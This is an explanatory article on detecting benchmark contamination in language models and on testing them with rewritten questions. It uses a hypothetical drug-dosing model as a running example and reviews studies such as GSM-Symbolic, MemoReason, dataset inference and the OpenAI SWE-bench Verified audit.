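Outsiders know about the copies and duplicates in Olmo 3's data only because its developers published that data. The lack of similar findings for models with secret training data doesn't show that their data is cleaner. If the dosing company built its product on another developer's model, it can search only the data it added itself.

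### How much exposure adds to a score

Finding a question in the training data doesn't show that the model benefited from it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test when there were ten copies or fewer, but jumped at about 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics.

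Spiesberger and colleagues got a very different result with semantic duplicates. They split each of three tests in half and gave Olmo 3 extra training on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Test and extra training | Half with copies or duplicates in training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
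| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
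| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had evidently learned to handle MuSR questions in general. Training on passages that resembled MuSR questions without duplicating them made little difference. The score on the related test, a set of detective puzzles, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this combination "shallow generalization".

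The other two tests do not fit the pattern well. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points. However, the model had already seen about half of that test before the experiment. With MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the half of the questions the model had seen, while semantic duplicates helped on both the seen and unseen halves. The semantic duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, a related test, by nearly 12 points, which looks like a broader improvement in programming.

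The evidence that MuSR gains don't carry over is also weak. Olmo 3 started at 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would score about 24%. A test that is far too hard for a model can't reveal a modest improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked answers for the extra training, so Olmo 3 may have gained partly by imitating better reasoning.

The results probably differ from those on the copied mathematics test because the models differed in what they could do beforehand. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters, and the clean models solved practically none of the problems, so such models could score only by memorising the text. Olmo 3 has seven billion parameters and could already answer two-thirds of the MuSR questions, so more examples could improve a method it partly had.

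Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a lower proportion of duplicates. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each question in half of MuSR. Olmo 3 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after training on the ordinary examples alone. The team estimates that duplicates of a given MBPP question occur at the same rate, four in 10,000, in Olmo 3's real data. But the effect could be much smaller in a full-sized training run. Because the team duplicated 125 questions at once, duplicates from one test made up 5% of the training data, and the models trained on that data ten times. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the comparison model got worse.

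These findings limit what a private test can show. If the company trained the model on questions closely related to the public dosing questions, its score on a matched private test could rise too, and the two scores would agree. A test from a different source would be more likely to reveal this.

### Whether such gains count as ability

A student who practises on past papers and then passes a new one has learned something, and the same argument applies to a model. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a stronger version, that developers may now be trying to put every common task into the training data rather than aiming for models that cope with unfamiliar tasks. Such a model could be very useful even if all its generalisation were shallow.

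People read a test score as an estimate of how well a model will do on a wider range of problems, and training on close relatives of the test questions can make that estimate too high. Suppose such training brings the dosing model to 92% on questions like those in the test, while it gets 75% of other dosing problems right. If only 30% of a hospital's orders resemble the test, the model's overall accuracy will be about 80%. The model did learn from the training, but its test score overstates its accuracy on the hospital's orders.

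It therefore seems right to count the gain as an ability across the range of problems where it holds, and to require the developer to show how wide that range is. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field alongside the main one, chosen so that the model scores well above chance. For the dosing company, the second test could use real orders from a hospital that had no part in the public test. If both scores rise after a new round of training, the improvement extends beyond the main test.

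### Asking the model to recite the test

An auditor without access to the training data can try to make the model reproduce the test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a thorough attempt. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, drawn from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the project's programmers fixed the bug. It must write its own fix, which has to pass tests it cannot see.

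OpenAI had GPT-5 try to draw details of each task out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, real fix and tests, and then had 15 turns to question the other models. It could change its instructions, rephrase its questions, or write the opening words of the other model's reply. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Because GPT-5 might have given away the answers, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

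All three models reproduced details that would be very hard to guess. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task description and wrote out the fix, including the exact condition the programmers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini was given only a task's number and produced the corrected rule for checking usernames, along with the line numbers where it belonged.

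This is strong evidence that the models had met those tasks in training. They may have learned the repairs from the projects' own public code rather than from the benchmark, but the effect on the score would be the same. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so nobody can tell from the audit how many points the exposure added. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair from it.

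OpenAI also checked 138 of the tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, but the 82 or so faulty tasks still amount to at least 16% of the 500.

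A faulty task can also reveal exposure. If it can't be passed from the description alone, a model that passes probably got the missing information in training or by looking up the answer during the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning included both the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

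A dosing auditor can do the same with mistakes in an answer key, such as those Krohn-Grimberghe found in the clinical-calculator test. A model has probably seen the key if it repeats such mistakes much more often than models that predate the test's publication.

A model's failure to recite a test is much weaker evidence. The developer may have trained it not to reproduce such text, or the model may have learned from reworded questions. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, the first 40% of each question from data it was known to have trained on, and kept the best of 16 attempts to complete it. On questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the overlap with the true ending was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they paraphrased the questions, the overlap fell to 0.21. A model that had trained on paraphrases would presumably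 do just as badly at reciting the originals.

### Comparing seen and unseen questions

Dataset inference looks for a fainter trace than recitation. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word in a text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. For a single question this shows very little, because a plainly worded question is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Over hundreds of questions, small differences can add up to a clear one. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) describe the procedure in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*:

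1. The auditor collects the suspect questions and a reference set of similar questions that the model cannot have seen.
2. For each question, the auditor calculates several scores from the model's word probabilities, such as how predictable the whole text is and how improbable its least likely words are.
3. On one part of the questions, a simple formula learns to combine these scores so as to separate the suspect set from the reference set.
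4. On the remaining questions, a statistical test checks whether the suspect set scores higher than chance would explain.

Getting a reference set is the main difficulty, unless the test has a matched private version. One variant therefore uses real questions with endings written by a small language model as the reference.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant, CoDeC, which needs no reference set. It puts another question from the same test before the one being measured. This usually makes the text easier to predict if the test was not in the training data, because the extra question shows the style and format. If the test was in the training data, the extra question may make prediction worse by disrupting the model's recall of memorised text. CoDeC reports the share of questions for which prediction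 got worse.

All these methods need the model's word probabilities, which the dosing company's product may not provide. Lan and colleagues developed a check that can work with answers alone. They make the model answer at once because written reasoning hides memorisation. A capable model can use it to work out the right answer whether or not it remembers that answer. With an open model, they write the beginning of the reply ("The final answer is") and let the model finish it. With a closed model, they can only instruct it to give the answer and nothing else. They then compare scores on the original questions and on versions with new wording and new numbers.

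DeepSeek-Math had trained on the practice questions that accompany the MATH test. When it answered without reasoning first, it got 37.3% of the originals right, 30.0% of reworded versions with the same numbers, and 20.4% of versions with new numbers. On GSM1k, which appeared after the model's training data ended, it got 16.0% of the originals and 18.3% of the renumbered versions. When models could reason first, their scores on original and renumbered questions did not differ significantly, which suggests the two sets were equally hard.

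Lan and colleagues convert each comparison into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1, which is easy to misread as the probability that the model is contaminated. It starts from the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no contamination. For p-values below about 0.37, the calculation is

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and confidence = B / (B + 1)

where e is the constant 2.718. B is the strongest support for contamination that the p-value could possibly provide, and the second step assumes even odds beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. That is the highest figure the evidence could justify from even odds, so a sceptic could reasonably settle on a lower one.

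The method suits dosing questions because most of them contain numbers that an auditor can change. But the new numbers must be as easy to calculate with as the old ones. If the original dose is 5 mg/kg for an 80 kg patient and the new one is 7 mg/kg for an 83 kg patient, a model answering without written reasoning may fail the second question only because the arithmetic is harder. Lan and colleagues also warn that instructions to skip the reasoning may stop working on commercial models as developers train them to reason step by step.

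Schaeffer and colleagues found that a steep drop in score when a model chooses its words more randomly may be another sign of memorised text. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can derail a recited solution. The experiment covered only very small models, and a large model that has memorised the solutions but can also solve the problems might not show such a drop.

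### How often the detectors are right

Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference, the variant with artificial endings and CoDeC on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the training data contained. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct. The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the result. The failures were also of very different kinds, which the average does not show.

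Dataset inference did well when it had a proper reference set. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on collections of 2,000 documents, where the models had trained on half of the collections. CoDeC was right in 16 because it declared every collection contaminated. The variant with artificial endings was right in only 12, because the model that wrote the endings had too little text to learn from and produced endings that were easy to tell from real ones. With far more text to learn from, this variant was right in 23.

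Dataset inference performed worse when the researchers applied it to real benchmarks. It wrongly identified all three sizes of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, as having trained on practice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The researchers had used each benchmark's test questions as the unseen reference. Practice and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, and these differences can produce false positives. Braun's check with a text classifier would help an auditor spot that problem in advance.

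The medical models are the closest to the dosing example. Seven of them had trained on practice questions from two medical exams, and dataset inference detected this exposure in 4 of 14 cases. It missed exposure to MedQA-USMLE in all seven models. It never wrongly reported exposure to the exams' test questions, but 10 of its 24 reports of no exposure were wrong.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still more reliable evidence about contamination than any of these methods. A regulator with the power to demand such records should probably do so before paying for a statistical audit.

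### How much exposure an audit can miss

A contamination detector may find nothing because the model never saw the test questions or because the audit was too weak to show that it had. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) work out how to distinguish these cases in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* Suppose the model has seen a share α of the *m* questions in a test, and the detector gives every question a score. The detector's efficacy, *e*, is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen questions' scores. An efficacy of 0.5 means the two averages differ by half a standard deviation, so the scores of the two groups overlap heavily.

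Only the seen questions raise the average for the whole test, so it goes up by α times the difference between the groups. Random variation in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is therefore

α × *e* × √*m*

An audit that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches real exposure 80% of the time needs this quantity to reach about 2.486. Rearranging gives

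smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (*e* × √*m*)

With 500 questions and an efficacy of 0.5, the result is 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.36), or about 22%. The model could have seen 100 of the 500 questions, and the audit would have less than an 80% chance of noticing. Shihab and colleagues give the smallest detectable share for other cases:

| Efficacy | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
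|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.7% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 24.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

Because of the square root, an auditor needs four times as many questions to detect a share half as large. Detecting 5% exposure with an efficacy of 0.5 would take nearly 10,000 questions, far more than most benchmarks have.

Shihab and colleagues warn that the formula is too optimistic for small samples. They used it to plan audits in nine experimental set-ups that had passed their checks. The formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the exposure, but the audits detected it only 1% to 74% of the time. This is probably because the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor for so few questions, although the researchers did not isolate the cause. They recommend simulating the exact test on questions whose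 status is known and choosing the sample size from the results.

The approximation should be better at 500 questions, but it matters less than the 22% figure's assumption that the average score of unseen questions is known exactly. In practice the auditor has to estimate that average. If the estimate comes from 250 unseen questions, the 500-question audit is only as informative as one with 167 questions and a known average, and the smallest detectable share rises to about 39%.

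Efficacy also depends on the form of the exposure. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of up to 200 questions and measured the trace with one common detector. Exact copies gave an efficacy of about 1.0 and paraphrases about 0.7. Training on the answers alone left no measurable trace. These numbers may not apply to a large commercial model. An outside auditor usually can't measure the numbers for such a model, because that requires questions the model is known to have seen and comparable ones it is known not to have seen.

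### What "no contamination found" means

Suppose the auditor of the dosing model runs a statistical detector with an efficacy of 0.5 on the 400 public questions, knows the unseen average well, and finds nothing. Beforehand, the auditor thought the model was equally likely to be clean or to have seen 100 of the questions. The detector would catch exposure to 100 questions 80% of the time, so the probability that the model saw them falls from 50% to about 17%. If the alternative was that the model had seen 40 questions, the detector would catch the exposure only about 26% of the time, and the probability would fall only to 44%.

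The effect of the missed exposure depends on how many answers the model memorised. If it memorised 40 answers and scored 92% overall, its accuracy on the other 360 questions is about 91%. With 100 memorised answers, its accuracy on the rest is about 89%. Both figures are within 3 points of the overall score, the margin in the company's claim. But with an efficacy of 0.25, the audit could easily miss 200 memorised answers, and accuracy on the rest could be as low as 84%.

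This arithmetic covers only memorised answers. It doesn't apply to soft contamination, which can also raise scores on questions that have no duplicate in the training data. A filter for matching text would miss most of the duplicates as well. "No contamination found" therefore means little unless the auditor says what kind of contamination the check could have found, and how much of it. For the dosing model, an informative version might be:

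> We searched all the data the company added for exact and reworded copies of the 400 questions, and found none. We could not search the original model's training data. Our statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting exposure if the model had seen at least 100 of the questions word for word. We did not measure how well it detects reworded questions.

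## Rewriting questions without changing what they demand

A perturbation test can show whether a score depends on the exact questions asked, even if the auditor can't tell which of them were in the training data. The auditor needs only black-box access, the ability to send a system inputs and read its outputs. The hard part is rewriting the questions without changing their difficulty, and some well-known drops in score came at least partly from rewrites that made the questions harder or ambiguous.

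### Kinds of rewrite

| What changes | What a drop can reveal | How the rewrite can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model relied on familiar phrasing | The new wording is vaguer or adds a step |
| Names of people, places or products | The model relied on what it already knew about them | The new names carry different information |
| Numbers | The model recalled an answer instead of calculating it | The arithmetic becomes harder |
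| Order of the answer options | The model remembered a letter or favours a position | An option such as "both A and B" stops making sense |
| Irrelevant detail | The model uses every number it sees | The detail turns out to matter |
| Names of variables and functions in code | The model recognised a familiar program | The old names explained what the code does |

For dosing questions, changing the numbers is most useful, because it makes a memorised answer wrong. Rewording alone gives weaker evidence of generalisation, since Xie and colleagues found that models can still recognise a memorised puzzle when its wording changes.

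Shuffling the options can show that a model has linked the answer to a letter. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a model that correctly chose B on an anatomy question from a medical test, then still chose B after a shuffle moved the correct answer to A. The model may have memorised the letter or may tend to choose B, and an auditor would need many shuffled questions to tell which.

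### One dosing question, three rewrites

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A doctor prescribes an antibiotic at 4 mg per kg of body weight. The patient weighs 70 kg, and the solution contains 40 mg per mL. How many mL make one dose? | 4 × 70 = 280 mg, and 280 / 40 = **7 mL** |
| New wording | A nurse is drawing up one dose of an antibiotic for a 70 kg patient. Each mL of solution holds 40 mg, and the order is for 4 mg/kg. What volume does the nurse need? | **7 mL** |
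| New numbers | A doctor prescribes an antibiotic at 6 mg per kg of body weight. The patient weighs 60 kg, and the solution contains 40 mg per mL. How many mL make one dose? | 6 × 60 = 360 mg, and 360 / 40 = **9 mL** |
| Irrelevant detail | The original question, plus: "The ward received 12 vials of the solution on Monday." | **7 mL** |

The new numbers keep the arithmetic about as easy as before. A weight of 140 kg would too, but the question might then require different medical knowledge, because pharmacists use an adjusted weight to dose some drugs when a patient is very heavy.

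Irrelevant details need the same care. If the extra sentence said that the patient weighed 75 kg last month, a careful reader might wonder which weight to use. If it mentioned kidney disease, the right dose could change.

### Running the comparison

1. The auditor fixes the rewriting rules before running the model, and applies them to every question.
2. A program or a pharmacist recalculates each answer from the rewritten question, without looking at the old answer.
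3. People who haven't seen the model's scores confirm that the two versions ask for the same thing and are equally difficult.
4. The auditor applies the same rules to a control set, made up of fresh questions that the model cannot have seen.
5. The auditor compares the drop on the public questions with the drop on the control questions.

Language models can draft the rewrites, but people have to check them. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the questions, answers and replacement rules for 100 documents. Fifteen people then checked the drafts, which took about 200 hours, and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

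Simple automatic edits can also go wrong. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used a program to delete the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, to test whether models would notice that something was missing. Of the 33 shortened messages he later checked, 14 could still be answered as they stood, and 24 broke off mid-word, which is a clue to the model that something is wrong.

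The control set deals with whatever difficulty the checkers miss. Suppose the dosing model falls from 92% to 84% when the auditor rewrites the public questions, and from 87% to 82% when the auditor rewrites the control questions in the same way. The excess drop is

(92 − 84) − (87 − 82) = 3 percentage points

Memory can't explain the 5-point drop on the control set, because the model never saw those questions. Memorisation could explain the extra 3 points lost on the public test. This calculation assumes that rewriting makes both sets harder by the same amount, so the rewriters shouldn't know which set a question belongs to. The 3-point difference is also noisier than either drop, because it combines the random error in four scores.

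The 5-point drop on the rewritten control questions still needs an explanation. If pharmacists also make more mistakes on them than on the originals, the rewrites are harder. If pharmacists find both versions equally easy, the model is fragile, and a hospital should care about that whether or not the test leaked.

### What the drops in GSM-Symbolic meant

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the 5,000 questions to 25 models. Most models scored lower than on the original 100. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating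 reasoning steps from their training data.

A program checked that the original question's numbers satisfied each template's conditions and produced the original answer. People reviewed ten filled-in examples per template and looked again at any question that fewer than two models got right.

But the new questions were slightly harder than the old ones. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-analysed the published results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. In the original paper's example template, the total number of toys is drawn from between 100 and 500, while the question it was based on has 62. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. The post estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, had an 86.6% chance of getting all three sums right with numbers near the original ones and an 82.1%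 chance with the template's. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

They also found that most of the drops were small enough to be chance. Individually, 21 of the 25 models showed no statistically significant difference, three did worse on the new questions and one did better. When they compared groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

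In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and compared each original question with its own variants. Eight models showed a significant change. They confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers, and when they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One model's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found was reliance on patterns from training.

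So the test probably detected some memorised patterns, but in far fewer models than its readers assumed. Długosz and colleagues reran only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### Irrelevant details that were relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops of up to 65 points when they added a sentence that looked relevant but shouldn't have changed the answer. Ivanova and her co-authors found that these drops were significant for every model and thought this was the most interesting part of the study.

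*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this experiment with GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original comparison, and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new sentences for 945 problems. The scores fell about as far as in 2024, when GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added sentence was irrelevant to its question, and passed only 117 of the 945. One rejected sentence said the goods had been on sale at another price last month, which leaves two prices to choose from. One accepted sentence said a worker had taken unpaid leave in February, but the question was about a later period. On the 117 questions that passed, the models' scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

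GPT-4o also coped with the clean questions, so the original drop was probably due more to ambiguous sentences than to a weakness that models have overcome since 2024. This conclusion is tentative because nobody outside Apple can check the original sentences, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The judging was also uncertain, since Claude Opus passed 36% of the sentences and GPT-5.5 passed 12%, but the drops on Opus's selection were also indistinguishable from zero.

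Filtering can also make a drop larger. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tests 14 models on GSM8K variants that differ more in meaning, using a filter with adjustable strictness. Grok 3's score fell by 1.1 points with no filter and by 14.0 with the strictest one. An auditor who chose the filter after seeing the scores could report almost any result in that range, so the filter should be fixed in advance along with the other rules.

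### Four versions of the same family

An auditor can also compare variants with one another, which avoids the need for an original question. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used a single puzzle: Alice has some brothers and some sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. They wrote four versions:

| Alice's brothers | Alice's sisters | Correct answer |
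|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The four versions are equally easy for a person, but in 60 attempts at each, GPT-4 was almost always right on the last and almost always wrong on the third. Testing only one of those two versions would have made the model look either reliable or incapable.

The team then tested whether the models struggled with the arithmetic or the family relationships. They kept the same kind of family but asked simpler questions, such as how many siblings Alice has, and chose the numbers so that the correct answers were still 7, 3, 5 and 2. The models did well on these questions. A dosing auditor could do the same by asking for "280 divided by 40" separately, to see whether a wrong dose comes from the arithmetic or from the steps before it.

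The study's 2026 journal version, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did clearly better but still varied a lot between versions of the same question. The reasoning models it names, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, are old, so the publication date makes the evidence look more current than it is.

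### Familiar and invented facts

MemoReason is the best recent evidence that familiar content helps a model. Tighidet and colleagues took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. To keep each version coherent, the replacements had to preserve the order of events and the relationships between numbers. If 9 injured and 5 dead made 14 casualties in the original, for example, the new numbers also had to add up.

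All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document. The drops were similar for weak and strong models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, lost 6.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, lost 7.8.

The models seem to have rarely ignored the document and answered from memory. Wrong answers about a fictitious document matched the true answer about the real one in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Knowing the subject seems to help a model follow the reasoning even when that knowledge doesn't supply the answer, but the experiment can't show how.

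Invented names might also make a document harder to read. The questions whose answers stayed the same partly test this, because the models answered them from the same fictitious documents. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those questions, so harder reading is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Longer written reasoning didn't remove the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, which lost about 3 points over all question types when it reasoned briefly and about 4 when it reasoned for longer.

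When a model already scores highly, a drop of a few points can mean a large proportional increase in errors. Across all question types, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 95.7% to 92.3%, but it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, with its error rate rising from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Someone auditing a model's dosing advice could run the same test with an invented antibiotic whose dosing rule appears in the question. A drop in accuracy would matter mainly for drugs that reached the market after the model was trained, and much less for drugs covered well in its training data.

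### Code with small changes

Programs suit perturbation tests because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open models on 19 programming benchmarks. They changed each input a little at a time, collected three answers at every level of change, and recorded the largest fall in performance from one level to the next:

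sensitivity = largest value of (score at one level − score at the next level)

If a model's scores at successive levels were 0.90, 0.88, 0.30 and 0.28, its sensitivity would be 0.58. The method assumes that scores drop suddenly when a model has memorised the text and gradually when it understands it. In *Memorization or Interpolation?* (2025), the same group had tried the idea on ordinary text and identified Bible passages that GPT-4o had memorised.

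Sensitivity reached 0.8 for StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Sensitivity was surprisingly low on Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs that many researchers suspect is in the training data. It ranged from 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other tests of program repair. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising from Defects4J rather than just memorising it.

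That reading is possible, but low sensitivity can't show that a benchmark is free of memorisation, since models can still solve some memorised problems after rewording. High sensitivity is also ambiguous. As the researchers point out, the model may have memorised the original or may never have learned enough to solve the altered version. Making the same changes to a control set of new programs would help distinguish these explanations. The models are also old by now, and some of the changes the paper lists, such as altering a constant, change what a program does and so belong in a counterfactual test.

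### Rewrites that ask for something harder

Some rewrites keep the subject matter but change the task. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice questions from the medical test MedQA with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct.

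All six models did worse, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so the drop suggests that the models rely on familiar answer patterns.

The rewritten questions are more demanding, though. A candidate can answer the original by picking the option that looks best, but in the new version has to be confident enough to reject every remaining option, including a treatment that is only second best. No doctors sat both versions, so nobody knows how far people's scores would fall. The result shows that the models depended on having the right answer among the options, but not how much of that dependence is a failure of reasoning.

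Taking away all the options changes the task even more. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that average accuracy on three medical tests fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when models had to produce the answer. Two versions of MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Producing an answer is harder than recognising one, so this isn't a perturbation test. But it would be a fair check on the dosing company if its public test is multiple choice, since a nurse's order doesn't include a list of doses to choose from.

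Even a plain rewording can add a reasoning step. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and gave them to six models. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on paraphrases and by 7.0 points on versions that described people or things without naming them. In these indirect versions, the reader first has to work out who or what the question is about.

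Two details make the averages hard to trust. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on paraphrases it wrote itself, so it may have phrased the questions in a way that suited it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the originals, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that strong is unlikely to have done so badly, so the scoring program may have failed to read its answers.

### Whether the drops are shrinking

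Superficial changes to a question probably have little effect on model accuracy. In July 2026, Afrasyab tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash on MedQA. In a run of 300 questions, shuffling the answer options changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Afrasyab also replaced the correct option with one stating that none of the others was correct. The models still picked a wrong option on 8% to 16% of the questions. In the 2025 study, the error rate on such questions ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 57% for Llama-3.3-70B. The newer models' apparent improvement may be partly due to Afrasyab's instructions, which warned them that the answer might not be listed, or to the different questions used in the two studies. Some of the remaining errors may also have occurred on questions where another option was defensible.

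The advantage from familiar facts shows no such trend. In MemoReason, the strongest model lost about as much as the weaker ones on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. The newest models in these studies are from mid-2026 and already have successors, so an auditor should use the figures to decide what to test, not to estimate how the product at hand will perform.

### Why a model may show no drop

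The simplest reason is that the rewritten questions never reached the model. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for such faults in their own perturbation tests of two small models on five safety benchmarks. They found five kinds that a reader could not have spotted in the final numbers.

In one case, a program that was supposed to change the labels on the answer options stored the new labels where the final scoring program didn't read them. On two benchmarks, 100% of these rewrites were therefore identical to the originals when they reached the model. An earlier check had found that only 0.2% were identical on one benchmark and 1.8% on the other, because it examined a different part of the software.

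Another program could find an answer in only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong, so a change in the style of the replies could look like a change in ability. The third failure was scoring that didn't follow a benchmark's own rules. On a test of social bias, the software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. One scoring fault appeared only while the team was repairing the label problem. The repaired program looked for the answer among the model's few most probable next words. When the answer wasn't there, the program recorded the same value for both versions of the question, which made the measured effect of rewriting exactly zero.

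The remaining two failures concerned the analysis. The team did not pair each question with its rewrite when calculating the uncertainty, which made the results look less certain than they were. They also applied the same formula to tests where a change should alter the answer and tests where it shouldn't, so the formula could penalise a model for being fair. Li and colleagues studied only their own software, so their findings don't show how common such faults are elsewhere.

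The dosing auditor can catch most of these problems with little effort by saving the exact text that reached the model, comparing it with the original, and reading a sample of replies next to the marks they received. These checks also matter when scores drop. If the correct answer has changed from 7 mL to 9 mL and the model still answers "7 mL", it may have memorised the old answer, or the software may have sent it the old question. The auditor needs to rule out the software error before accusing the company of memorisation.

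A model can also avoid a drop in score because it trained on the same kind of rewrite. The templates for GSM-Symbolic are public, and anyone can fill them with new numbers to make as many training questions as they like. A model trained on those questions would have practised every type of question in a test built from the same templates many times, even if the test used new numbers.

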